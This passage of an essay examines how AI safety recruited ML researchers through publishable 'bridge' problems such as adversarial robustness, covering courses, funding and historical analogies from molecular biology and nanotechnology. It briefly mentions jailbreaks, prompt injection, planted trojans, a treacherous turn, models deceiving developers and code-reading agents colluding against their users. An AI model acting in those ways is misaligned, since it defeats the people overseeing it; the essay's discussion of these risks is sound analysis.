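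Hendrycks and Woodside rated the importance of adversarial robustness at three out of three, up from two the year before, because they thought a safe superintelligence would have to be highly reliable. They also listed its usefulness for "safety community building efforts" as a reason to work on it. The academic paper did not give that reason for this problem. Elsewhere in the post, Hendrycks and Woodside similarly called one form of honesty research "a very easy sell to the ML community" and suggested that work on hidden functions could help safety researchers build careers.

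The order of the problems also changed with the audience. The post began with power-averseness, the problem of building systems that do not gain more power than they need. Hendrycks and Woodside gave it the highest rating for importance and said that only a handful of people were studying it. The academic paper had mentioned power-seeking in only half a sentence, near the end of the alignment section, and had discussed malware at much greater length.

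By 2025 a major funder was giving ML researchers both the technical problem and the safety reason for working on it. Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of safety research, planned to spend $40 million, and put adversarial machine learning first. Its staff wrote that adversarial testing was necessary to give AI systems a low probability of "catastrophic failure". They had also narrowed the problem to finding inputs that lead a language model to pursue a forbidden goal competently, so an input that made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon would no longer have qualified.

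### The ML Safety course

Hendrycks spent eight months turning this material into a course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, which the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he directs, announced in 2022. The best-known existing course, *AGI Safety Fundamentals*, had given hundreds of people a conceptual overview. The new course was for people who already knew ML, and it included lectures, readings and programming assignments so that a university could teach it. Its designers thought most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk, and that anyone trying to recruit more ML researchers should not assume this.

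The course had seven parts. The first reviewed deep learning, and the second covered hazard analysis, drawing on the safety practices of other industries. The third covered robustness and included an assignment in which students programmed several adversarial robustness methods. The next three covered monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The last part set out the arguments that AI might cause an existential catastrophe and some ways it could happen, and ended with an assignment that encouraged students to judge the arguments for themselves.

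The course's introductory lecture included an overview of possible existential hazards, and the announcement linked several technical topics to them. According to the announcement, the course covered trojans, which are hidden functions planted in a model, mainly because methods for finding them might also detect a treacherous turn. The course was therefore more open than the paper, although it left the full argument until students had spent weeks on technical work. The center compared this order to that of other special-topics courses, which usually leave the wider importance of their subject until last. The notice for *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* (2023), an eight-week run of the course, also listed existential risk last among its topics.

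Because the course was for ML researchers, its designers left out areas of safety that did not yet have an experimental ML component. Power-averseness had come first in the list for the risk community, but its lecture was not ready when the course opened because there was so little experimental work to teach. This could happen even if nobody considered the problem unimportant, since a course built around existing experiments will cover well-studied problems more easily than neglected ones.

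Hendrycks later used a different order for a wider public. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes the free online version of his textbook as having three modules, on what AI can do, the major risks and how to govern it. Readers reach the risks in the second module, without having to get through technical work first.

### University courses in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first course on AI safety. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Barak, 2025) opens with a chart of predictions for the next decade, ranging from utopia to the collapse of civilisation. Barak told prospective students that the course would focus on avoiding the worst corner of the chart. Most of his questions were technical, such as whether a model could withstand deliberately altered inputs without becoming less capable on ordinary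 ones.

The schedule for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) put adversarial robustness third, after an introduction and a lecture on how companies train language models. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, was one of the guest lecturers. The subject had moved from photographs of pandas to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read). In the planned experiment, one team of students would collect jailbreaks and another would study how a model's answers changed with more reasoning effort. Lectures on AI systems that improve themselves and on systems that deceive their developers came later in the term.

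In a note about his possible conflict of interest, Barak wrote that he would see it as a great success if his students went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. He assumed that applicants already knew AI might transform the world, and he made them reproduce a recent experiment on misaligned models before they could apply, so he was not trying to win over indifferent people. The class had 65 students, according to Harvard's course evaluation (2025). The enrollment shows that a university can now fill a safety course that discusses catastrophe from the first day, but it is poor evidence about what would persuade a researcher who has never thought about the subject.

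The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto taught by the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich, is more restrained. Its first week covers how fast AI is becoming more capable, on the ground that the risks depend on this, and its fourth covers adversarial attacks. The course description refers to "risks and failure modes" of more autonomous systems and does not mention extinction, though power-seeking is a topic in the tenth week. The course also has a practical appeal for doctoral students. According to the description, so many basic questions are open that the field is "unusually accessible to new contributions", and students should aim to have a viable research project with a novel result by the end of term.

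The main difference from the 2022 course is the order of topics. Hendrycks taught robustness first and argued for existential risk afterwards, while Barak and Liokumovich began with where AI might be heading and then moved to technical problems. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025), a five-day course, also listed the alignment problem as its first topic. David Krueger was a guest tutor and Yoshua Bengio a guest lecturer. A decade earlier, Krueger had failed to interest most of Bengio's laboratory in the subject.

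### Mathematicians and theorists

Recruiters have since used the same method with people outside ML. Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026) invited mathematicians to turn straight to their own field, where they would find an explanation of its relevance, a theorem and at least one open problem. He promised that the problems required no experience of AI safety. His first sentence warned that AI "threatens to outrun human understanding and control", and he wrote in the introduction that the survey's purpose was to recruit mathematicians. The danger he described at most length was gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to systems they do not understand.

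His section for logicians shows how such a problem works. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose that the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s, shows that they do not:

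If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If PA, a standard system of arithmetic, can prove φ, then each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes φ true. PA can verify this reasoning, so it proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and both programs cooperate.

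Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so Levine asked how long a proof they must be able to check for this to work. A logician could publish an answer without caring about AI. The question matters for safety because AI agents that can inspect each other's code might cooperate where people could not, or collude against the people they are meant to serve.

Another of his problems, for probabilists, is how to infer what an AI system believes from what it does. For example, an agent might choose between two treatments when a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter gradually raises the probability of that factor and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect the two to do equally well, which reveals something about its estimate of their effects. An existing theorem shows that this method can recover a competent agent's whole causal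 model, given unlimited and exact observations. Levine asked how many ordinary, noisy experiments it would take.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were among the six people who proved the FairBot result. The result suits a logician very well, but it belongs to the logic-based research that MIRI favoured, which had little to offer a deep learning student in 2015. Whether something is a bridge problem therefore depends on whom it is meant to recruit, and some of the older alignment research that ML recruiters passed over may be useful for recruiting in other fields.

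The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, is recruiting from still more disciplines through the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. UK AISI wrote its research priorities as separate questions for different fields and, like Levine, advised readers to skip to their own. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it offers researchers up to £1 million, which removes much of the professional disadvantage of changing subject. It also tells applicants that without progress on alignment, future systems may operate in ways people cannot fully understand or control.

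AISI's alignment team was blunter in a post about its own agenda. It wrote about systems that pursue harmful courses of action outside human control, and stated that no known technical safeguard is reliable "past AGI". Hendrycks had avoided the term AGI four years earlier. The team also chose its problems differently from those who promoted adversarial examples. OpenAI's researchers had taken a puzzle that ML researchers already found interesting and argued that it was related to alignment. The AISI team planned to sketch the argument that an advanced system is safe, look for the gaps, and turn as many as possible into well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science. Problems chosen this way should have a clearer link to alignment, but researchers in those fields may not already want to solve them, which helps explain why AISI also offers grants.

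## Why would publishable problems attract researchers whom warnings did not?

ML researchers choose their topics under professional constraints that warnings do not relax. These constraints are tightest for doctoral students, who have about five years to build a publication record.

### A doctoral student's choice

Hendrycks and Woodside described these constraints in 2022, earlier in the series of posts that included their list of open problems. They estimated that students at leading American departments typically lead two papers at top conferences during a five- or six-year doctorate. Students who become professors at top universities usually have at least eight.

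A student starting in 2016 might have been choosing between two projects, a defence against adversarial examples and a way to stop a system from tampering with its own reward. For the defence, the student would have had a standard set of images, a limit on how far an attacker could alter them, and published scores for other defences. The student could run an experiment, see whether the score had gone up, and change something. The reviewers would probably have worked on similar problems and been able to recognise a good result.

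The reward project had no agreed test. The student would have to build one, persuade reviewers that it measured something real, and then make progress on it. After a rejection, the student would find it hard to tell whether the reviewers disliked the method, the test or the whole subject.

Whether a paper is accepted also depends partly on luck. At NIPS in 2014, the organisers gave the same 10% of submissions to two committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%. A student therefore needs several attempts, preferably on a problem where reviewers at least agree about what counts as success.

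Suppose the student can finish four projects and needs two acceptances to get the next job. If each defence has a 60% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least two acceptances is

1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 82%.

If each reward project has a 20% chance of acceptance, the same calculation gives 18%. These acceptance rates are invented, but they show how a threefold difference in one paper's chances can become a larger difference in a researcher's career prospects.

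A warning changes neither number. A student who becomes convinced that AI may cause a catastrophe still has an 18% chance with the reward project, and might sensibly leave it to someone with a permanent job. Even a student who has never thought about catastrophes has an 82% chance with the defence.

Many students can't choose their research topic. They usually work on whatever their adviser has a grant for, and even at top departments the grant may come from a defence agency with strict conditions. Recruiters therefore had to interest professors as well, and a professor could more easily fit adversarial examples into an existing project on image recognition than start a new project on reward tampering.

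### Why benchmarks matter so much in ML

Hendrycks and Woodside argued that ML researchers rely on measurement because theory gives them little guidance. Researchers often cannot explain why a successful technique works, so they find out which ideas are good by trying many and comparing the results. This requires a score that different laboratories can calculate in the same way. A good score also reveals small improvements, so that one group can build on another's. Asking people to judge each result is slower and more expensive, and their judgements vary. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that anyone who wants ML researchers to take up a new problem should first define a good metric for it.

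Image classification had the best-known metrics. Few researchers cared about classifying images for its own sake, but methods that did well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, often worked on other tasks too. University researchers also liked image classification because a clever idea could still improve the results, while in language processing more of the progress came from making models bigger, which few universities could afford. A researcher who took up adversarial examples could keep using the same images and models, and keep the audience of the largest part of the field.

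Benchmarks attract research, but the research is not always good. Hendrycks and Woodside complained that researchers published methods that improved one measure at the expense of another, or omitted a dataset on which their method did badly, and that reviewers sometimes failed to notice. A recruiter who supplies a benchmark can expect papers, but still has to check whether a higher score means a safer system.

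### What moves leading researchers

According to Hendrycks and Woodside, ML researchers care more about whether a problem is interesting than whether it is useful. The two also thought that money alone could not recruit the leading figures. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had kept university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and Yoshua Bengio had stayed in academia, although companies would gladly have paid for more of their time. This is weak evidence, because two of the three had taken company jobs, and companies could also offer them computing power that universities lacked. It suggests that money alone would not have been enough, but not that money was unimportant.

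Hendrycks and Woodside gave two reasons why warnings failed. First, researchers judged critics by a "contribution to complaint ratio", which was poor for people who complained about the field's dangers but had produced little that ML researchers valued. Second, many researchers hoped their work would do great good and disliked hearing that it might do great harm. Someone who works on making AI more capable has a motive to dismiss the risk, because accepting it would mean feeling guilty or making a large personal sacrifice to change topic.

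A technical problem avoids both difficulties. Proposing one is a contribution, and researchers can take it up without having to admit that they did anything wrong.

The account rests mainly on Hendrycks's own experience of the field, as he and Woodside acknowledged. It fits Stuart Russell poorly, because his textbook should have given him an excellent ratio, yet Krueger's colleagues in Montreal dismissed him anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside could reply that ML researchers have to recognise the contribution, and that deep learning researchers gave Russell little credit for work on older methods. That is plausible, but it means a distinguished career protects a critic from dismissal only if it was in an area those researchers value.

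### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Economists have studied scientists' choice of topic with much better data, mostly in medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the grant system of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost anything, but it also sets money aside for calls on particular topics, often to fill a gap it has noticed in the research it funds. Philanthropists who fund alignment research have much the same purpose.

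Kyle Myers used text-matching software to score how closely each call resembled each scientist's earlier papers. Two documents scored highly if both made frequent use of terms that were rare elsewhere. In his online appendix, Myers reported about 20.2 million pairs of scientists and calls, covering roughly 140,000 scientists who might have applied. On average, a given scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call. He estimated what changed that chance with a model of this form:

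Pr(apply) = α + σ × similarity + φ × purse + δ × rivals + error

The purse is the total money on offer, and rivals are the other applicants a scientist should expect. Leaving out rivals would make scientists look less interested in money than they are, because a large purse also attracts competitors. Comparing σ with φ shows how much extra money makes up for a call being further from a scientist's own work.

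It takes a large increase in funding to change a scientist's direction substantially. In the study, moving a scientist by one standard deviation on the similarity scale required a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at an extra $1 million a year. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), gave the elasticity as about 0.1, so a 10% rise in expected funding would change a scientist's direction by about 1%.

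These moves were small. Myers illustrated their scale with the example of a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Likely next projects included a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method of tracking genetic changes in viruses. Projects about as similar as these are one standard deviation apart.

According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, a call in the top percentile for similarity to a researcher's work had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of one at the 80th percentile. A call could therefore be fairly close to someone's work and still have little chance of attracting them.

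Scientists who won targeted grants published at least as much as those with open grants and kept to their new direction afterwards, so Myers did not conclude that targeted funding was a waste. But a recruiter who cannot quadruple anyone's funding has good reason to look for a problem closer to what researchers already work on.

### What happens to those who move

In a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their existing work. The further a researcher moved, the less impact the new work had, and the decline was steep. They called this the "pivot penalty" and found it almost everywhere they looked.

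An outside evaluator, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of moving to a new area. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. This last point matters more to someone judging the research than to the student doing it. If recognition comes ten years late, the work may have been worth doing, but the student still had to look for a job without that recognition.

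Applicants for doctoral places are also less likely to be admitted if they change discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university from 2013 to 2023, 38.5% of which were for a different subject from the applicant's last degree. After adjusting for grades, test scores, demographics and other factors, it found that an average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 5.3%, or 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%. Lowering an applicant's undergraduate grade average by 0.06 points on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

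Students admitted after an average change of subject graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. They published about as much as their peers and received about as many citations, so there was no sign of a reward for the added difficulty. Students were not randomly assigned to change subject, so some of these differences may come from the kind of people who do.

In Xiang and colleagues' study, having a referee who had published in the new field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, although the result was not statistically significant on their main measure. A student moving from ML into alignment research might similarly benefit from knowing someone already in the field.

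### A short step from existing work

None of these studies covered AI safety, and the disciplinary changes that Xiang and colleagues measured, such as from physics to astronomy, were larger than the move from classifying images to protecting image classifiers. But the studies all suggest that researchers respond far more readily to problems close to their current work than to problems that require retraining. On that evidence, it should have been much easier to recruit researchers to work on adversarial examples than on MIRI's problems in logic, regardless of which work was more useful.

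Changing research direction is probably easier in ML than in medicine. Myers noted that a piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a student who turns to adversarial examples can keep using the same computers and much of the same software. Most ML researchers also moved to deep learning within a few years once it began to produce better results, which shows that the field can change direction quickly when the rewards are large enough.

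Even then, Hendrycks and Woodside say, few researchers who led the field before deep learning led it afterwards. The exceptions they give are some older professors of computer vision, who had already learned similar skills by working on recognising patterns in images. This fits the pivot penalty, and suggests that people can change direction quickly even when their expertise does not transfer.

A funder could avoid these drawbacks by supporting people who already work on the subject. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, supports this approach because scientists who move to unfamiliar topics may produce less influential work. The approach would have been of limited use in 2015, when few people worked on alignment.

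The first step is short only if the bridge problem is close to ordinary ML, but the closer it is, the further its researchers may still be from alignment when they have solved it. Dividing a long move into two shorter ones makes it easier overall if difficulty rises faster than distance. If every move carries a fixed penalty, two moves are harder than one. Xiang and colleagues found some sign of a fixed penalty: before any adjustment for grades, applicants who made small changes of subject did about as badly in admissions as those who made large ones. This is weak evidence about ML researchers, but it gives no support to the idea that the second step will be easy.

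### The same incentives reward staying

Suppose the student's defence against adversarial examples succeeds. Five years later the student has working code, regular collaborators and a name that reviewers recognise, and would give up much of that advantage by moving to alignment. The incentives that made the bridge problem attractive now favour another paper on the same subject.

Research on other scientists suggests that these incentives are strongest early in a career. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a one-standard-deviation increase in a researcher's specialisation was associated with about 25% more citations per paper, and the benefit was greatest for early-career researchers. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive tenth of scientists changed topic less than others in the first 12 years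 of their careers and more than others after that. The early difference may partly reflect other scientists giving up on topics where they were making no progress. If ML researchers behave the same way, someone who published their first paper, on adversarial examples, in 2017 would not reach the period when productive scientists switch more than others until 2029.

*Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* proposes that scientists enter a new area hoping to improve their reputation and leave if it doesn't improve. If so, the researchers most likely to leave a bridge problem are those who did least well at it. These incentives would not steer them towards alignment in particular, since a student whose adversarial defence failed could just as well start making image classifiers more accurate.

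Incentives can also change what researchers believe. Hendrycks and Woodside observed that researchers have an incentive to think their own problem needs many more years of work, and students to believe in their adviser's line of research even when it is out of date. Someone who took up adversarial examples as a first step may come to sincerely believe they are the central problem. Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that research could drift from its purpose when the people doing it did not share the original motive, and they wanted researchers and funders who did share it to watch for this drift.

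Professional incentives could still draw researchers from bridge problems to alignment problems if the latter gained their own benchmarks and reviewers. Researchers could then make this move for the same reasons they took up bridge problems, without becoming more worried about catastrophe. But this would work only for the parts of alignment that somebody had found a way to measure. It would not have worked for power-averseness, which Hendrycks's course at first left out for lack of experiments.

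## Have other sciences recruited people through tractable problems?

Studies of grants and careers show how far scientists will move from their research topics in a few years, but not what happens over decades to a field that starts with a large question and grows by offering newcomers a smaller problem. Molecular biology, consciousness research and nanotechnology all grew in roughly this way, and their histories show whether the newcomers ever took up the founders' question. Eric Drexler, in nanotechnology, was the only founder who also warned of a catastrophe.

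### Molecular biology and the phage group

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, turned to biology because of an idea of Niels Bohr's. Physicists had accepted the quantum as a basic fact because classical mechanics could not explain why atoms are stable. According to *Mario Ageno and the status of biophysics*, Bohr suggested in 1932 that biologists might likewise have to accept life as a basic fact that chemistry and physics could not explain. Bohr never turned this into a research programme, but Delbrück hoped to find a paradox in living things like those that had led to quantum mechanics. He said in an interview, Harding's *Max Delbrück* (1979), that he wanted to discover something simple behind the endless complications of biochemistry.

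Delbrück arrived at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to study heredity in fruit flies, but he could not get through the specialist papers. In the same building, the chemist Emory Ellis was working on bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. When Ellis put phages on a plate covered with bacteria, each particle made a hole about a millimetre wide by the next morning, so anyone could count the viruses by counting the holes. Delbrück saw this as a way to do simple experiments on something like atoms in biology, and he stopped working on flies.

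A 1943 experiment shows why the work suited a physicist. Delbrück and Salvador Luria wanted to know how bacteria become resistant to phages. Contact with the virus might make a small, constant proportion of them resistant, or a few might already have become resistant by mutation. The only way to find resistant bacteria was to expose them to the virus, so the two explanations seemed impossible to tell apart. Luria grew many separate cultures and compared the number of survivors in each. If contact caused resistance, the counts should differ only by chance, with a variance about equal to their mean. If mutation caused it, the counts should vary much more, because a bacterium that mutated *k* divisions before the test would leave about 2ᵏ resistant descendants. A culture with a mutation ten divisions back would have about 1,024 resistant bacteria, while many others would have few or none.

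The counts varied far more than chance allowed, so mutation was the explanation. Luria had written to Delbrück with the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent him the full mathematical theory, according to *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), part of the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Delbrück. The result was also the first real evidence that bacteria have genes. The experiment was cheap and quick, and Delbrück learned something from it about the question he had come to biology to answer.

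Luria thought phage research needed more people, and in 1945 Delbrück began teaching a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers. Delbrück had tried a similar course at Vanderbilt University, where the undergraduates could not divide 5 × 10⁷ by 3 × 10⁴. The Cold Spring Harbor course was for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists, and the physicist Leo Szilard took it in 1947. The academy's *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) records that it ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. At least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

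That is nearly a quarter, although Delbrück remembered "only a few" of the students becoming phage workers. He thought the course had also helped by producing many people who could understand the phage literature. The figure is a poor guide to how many ML researchers would move into AI safety, because people who took a test and gave up part of their summer to learn about phages were probably already interested.

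Delbrück also made the field easier to join. Until 1944 most researchers used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could not compare results. He negotiated a "phage treaty" under which they would concentrate on seven phages and a single strain of bacteria. This made results comparable, much as a benchmark does in ML. His first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people. From 1950 the meetings took place every year at Cold Spring Harbor, and hundreds came.

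### What drew the physicists

The field's best-known advertisement was *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book by the quantum physicist Erwin Schrödinger. According to the historian of science Daniel Kevles in the *London Review of Books*, Schrödinger argued that living processes must obey the laws of physics but probably cannot be reduced to them. One of the book's central chapters drew on a paper that Delbrück had written with two colleagues in Berlin. James Watson, Francis Crick and several other pioneers of molecular biology later said that the book had influenced them.

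Greslehner (2023), in *"Molecular Biology"—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?*, reviewed doubts about this story. Some historians think that molecular biologists who wrote their own history exaggerated the role of famous physicists. Delbrück himself thought the book had publicised genetics more than phages. The book also appeared at a good time. The biologist François Jacob, quoted by Greslehner, recalled that many young physicists were shocked by the atomic bomb and tired of slow experiments on large machines. Some who moved to biology had worked on the Manhattan Project, according to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*.

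*Return to Caltech* (1993) notes that up to 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from the biological ones. By the physicists' own accounts, a famous scientist told many of them openly about a large question, and the phage group then gave them an experiment to do. If those accounts are right, this was closer to direct recruitment followed by a tractable problem than to the route the bridge-problem argument describes.

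Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis, fits the argument better. He was already publishing on phages when Delbrück and Luria noticed his papers. Delbrück invited him to Nashville early in 1943, and at the end of that year Luria gave a seminar in St. Louis that convinced Hershey of the possibilities of phage genetics. In 1952 he and Martha Chase showed that a phage's DNA, not its protein, is mainly what enters the bacterium. Hershey had worked on the tractable problem for his own reasons and then took up the question of what genes are made of, although Delbrück and Luria, who cared about that question, had sought him out.

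Watson, a student of Luria's, and Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, sixteen years after Delbrück reached Caltech and eight years after the first course. The newcomers had helped explain how a gene could be copied, but they did not find the paradox that had brought Delbrück to biology. According to *Optimism, Persistence, and Our Collective Crystal Ball*, he eventually accepted that living systems follow the ordinary laws of physics and chemistry. He did not give up Bohr's idea entirely, though, and told Harding in 1978 that psychology and molecular biology might still need a similar approach.

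### Warren Weaver's science of man

Much of the money for this new biology came from the Rockefeller Foundation, which had different aims. It brought Delbrück to America on a fellowship and later paid half of his $2,500 salary at Vanderbilt to give him time for research. Warren Weaver, who had trained in mathematics and physics, ran its natural sciences division from 1932. He wanted to create "a new science of Man", and in a 1934 report he asked whether scientists could learn to breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control and "rationalize human behavior".

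Weaver pursued this by paying people to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to biology. *The Management of Science* (Kohler, 1976) describes Weaver's favourite method as a grant of about $6,700 a year for a specific project, usually for three years. Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University received one to experiment with heavy water. Bohr and two colleagues received another to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, and only seven were in endocrinology and nutrition, two of the subjects closest to the study of human behaviour.

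Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected that such a plan would lead scientists to choose subjects for the grants rather than out of interest. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who reviewed the programme, partly agreed. He warned that whenever a foundation announced an interest, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it. But he kept the programme going and gave Weaver more control over it.

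The programme moved away from the science of man without anyone having to renounce it. Fosdick became president of the foundation in 1936, and the following year he moved endocrinology, nutrition and sex biology to the medical division. These subjects had gone out of fashion by then, and Kohler says Weaver was rather relieved to lose them. Weaver asked to expand into organic chemistry instead, and in 1938 he coined the name "molecular biology" for what was left. In Kohler's account, the earlier link with psychiatry had protected Weaver's basic research at a time when the trustees wanted socially useful results. The programme ran until 1951, and by the 1950s government and industry were paying for such research on a larger scale, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

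In this case, the researchers kept working on the tractable problem, and Weaver, the founder, dropped the original question within about five years. This is hard to regret, since part of his original aim was eugenic and a field loses something by leaving its founding question only if that question was a good one.

At Caltech, Delbrück saw other donors' money go to research that had little to do with what they wanted studied. He sat on the committee that spent the Hixon Fund, a gift meant for research on juvenile delinquency. Every year the committee struggled to find basic research with even a remote connection to the subject. It eventually made Roger Sperry, who studied the brain, the Hixon Professor and left him to work out the connection. A stricter donor could also do harm. Ellis's fellowship was for cancer research, and he had reasoned that phages were a good way to study viruses that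 might cause cancer. After a year the donor decided that phages were too remote from cancer and sent him back to studying tumours.

### The neural correlates of consciousness

Crick, who had trained as a physicist before he became a biologist, later helped start another field, the study of how brain activity produces conscious experience. Many neuroscientists considered this a question for philosophers. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Crick and Christof Koch, a Caltech neuroscientist who had also trained in physics, noted that most work on the brain did not mention consciousness. They proposed to begin with vision and leave aside emotion, self-awareness and a precise definition of consciousness. Researchers would look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a particular conscious experience.

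When a person attends to an object, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement. Crick and Koch suggested that the brain might bind these responses together by making the neurons fire in rhythm, at 40 to 70 cycles a second, and that this rhythm was a candidate correlate of consciousness. Their hypothesis was specific enough to test. By 2003 they no longer believed that such rhythms were sufficient for consciousness, but other researchers had continued to search for correlates without relying on that hypothesis.

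A technique called binocular rivalry shows why the problem was tractable. An experimenter shows one picture to the left eye and a different one to the right. The viewer usually sees one picture for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture changes. Neurons whose activity follows the switch are therefore responding to what the viewer sees and not only to what reaches the eyes. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to report which picture they saw. About a fifth of the neurons in the first visual areas of the cortex followed the monkey's report, compared with about nine in ten in a later area, the inferior temporal cortex.

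Logothetis had published his first experiment of this kind in 1989, a year before Crick and Koch's paper. Vision researchers already had the methods, so they could join the search without retraining. Crick helped partly through his reputation, which made the subject harder to dismiss. Regular meetings followed, including a large conference in Tucson in 1994 and, from 1997, the annual conferences of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, where neuroscientists and psychologists met philosophers.

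Some of the newcomers took up the large question. Researchers proposed general theories of consciousness, and Koch became a leading supporter of one, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole. But a scientist can spend a career studying correlates without asking why any brain activity comes with experience, the question that the philosopher David Chalmers called the "hard problem".

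Progress was slow even on the tractable part. In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 Koch conceded. That same year, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. In 2025 a large experiment, designed in part by supporters of competing theories, contradicted important predictions of both integrated information theory and its main rival. More than thirty years after Crick and Koch's paper, the field is well established, but experiments on correlates have gained respect more easily than theories that address the large question.

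### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, wanted to know whether people could build machines out of individual molecules, which he called assemblers, that would build almost anything else atom by atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he promised great wealth and better medicine, but warned that self-copying assemblers might spread out of control and consume the living world. He published a detailed technical account, *Nanosystems*, only in 1992.

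Muehlhauser (2017) examined the result in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which he wrote partly to help the organisation decide how to build up research on the risks of AI. He found that Drexler's supporters had written for the public before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of chemists, the scientists they most needed to recruit. Many chemists resented the attention Drexler received, and some wrongly believed it had earned him a lot of money.

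The funding came later and went to other people. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Chemists and materials scientists used the money to study fine particles, carbon nanotubes, coatings and electronics. Many could describe their existing work as nanotechnology because the official definition depended mostly on size. An early version of the 2003 law called for a study of whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already researching.

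Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had helped promote the initiative, argued that assemblers could not work. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would need to hold many atoms at once, but its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that his designs would push reactive molecules together mechanically. He added that cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Smalley replied that those machines work only in water and make a limited range of materials, and he accused Drexler and his circle of scaring children.

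In the about seventeen years between Drexler's book and the 2003 law, the newcomers kept the name and the tractable problems but dropped his question. The case seems to support recruiting through technical problems first, since Drexler began with bold public claims and lost the scientists. Muehlhauser is more cautious. He says doubts about whether assemblers are possible may explain the whole outcome, and he is unsure that the quarrel mattered. A 2006 National Research Council review found that nobody could reliably predict what such machines might achieve, and it recommended experiments.

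Muehlhauser noticed the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Cryonicists also sought publicity early and criticised scientists in the closest field, cryobiology, which studies living tissue at low temperatures. According to a history by a cryonicist, cryobiologists responded by changing their professional societies' rules to keep cryonicists out and threatening to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. These are only two cases, and in both, most scientists also doubted the central claim.

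### What the successful fields had in common

Sociologists have tried to explain more generally why some new fields succeed. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared them to political movements. In their theory, people who want to change a field have to organise, because they are asking for attention, jobs and money that other people now have. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes the four conditions that they thought made success more likely:

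1. High-status people are dissatisfied with the field's main direction.
2. The movement can get money, jobs and prestige.
3. Its members have places where they can spend a long time with possible recruits.
4. They describe their ideas in ways that match what people in the field already care about.

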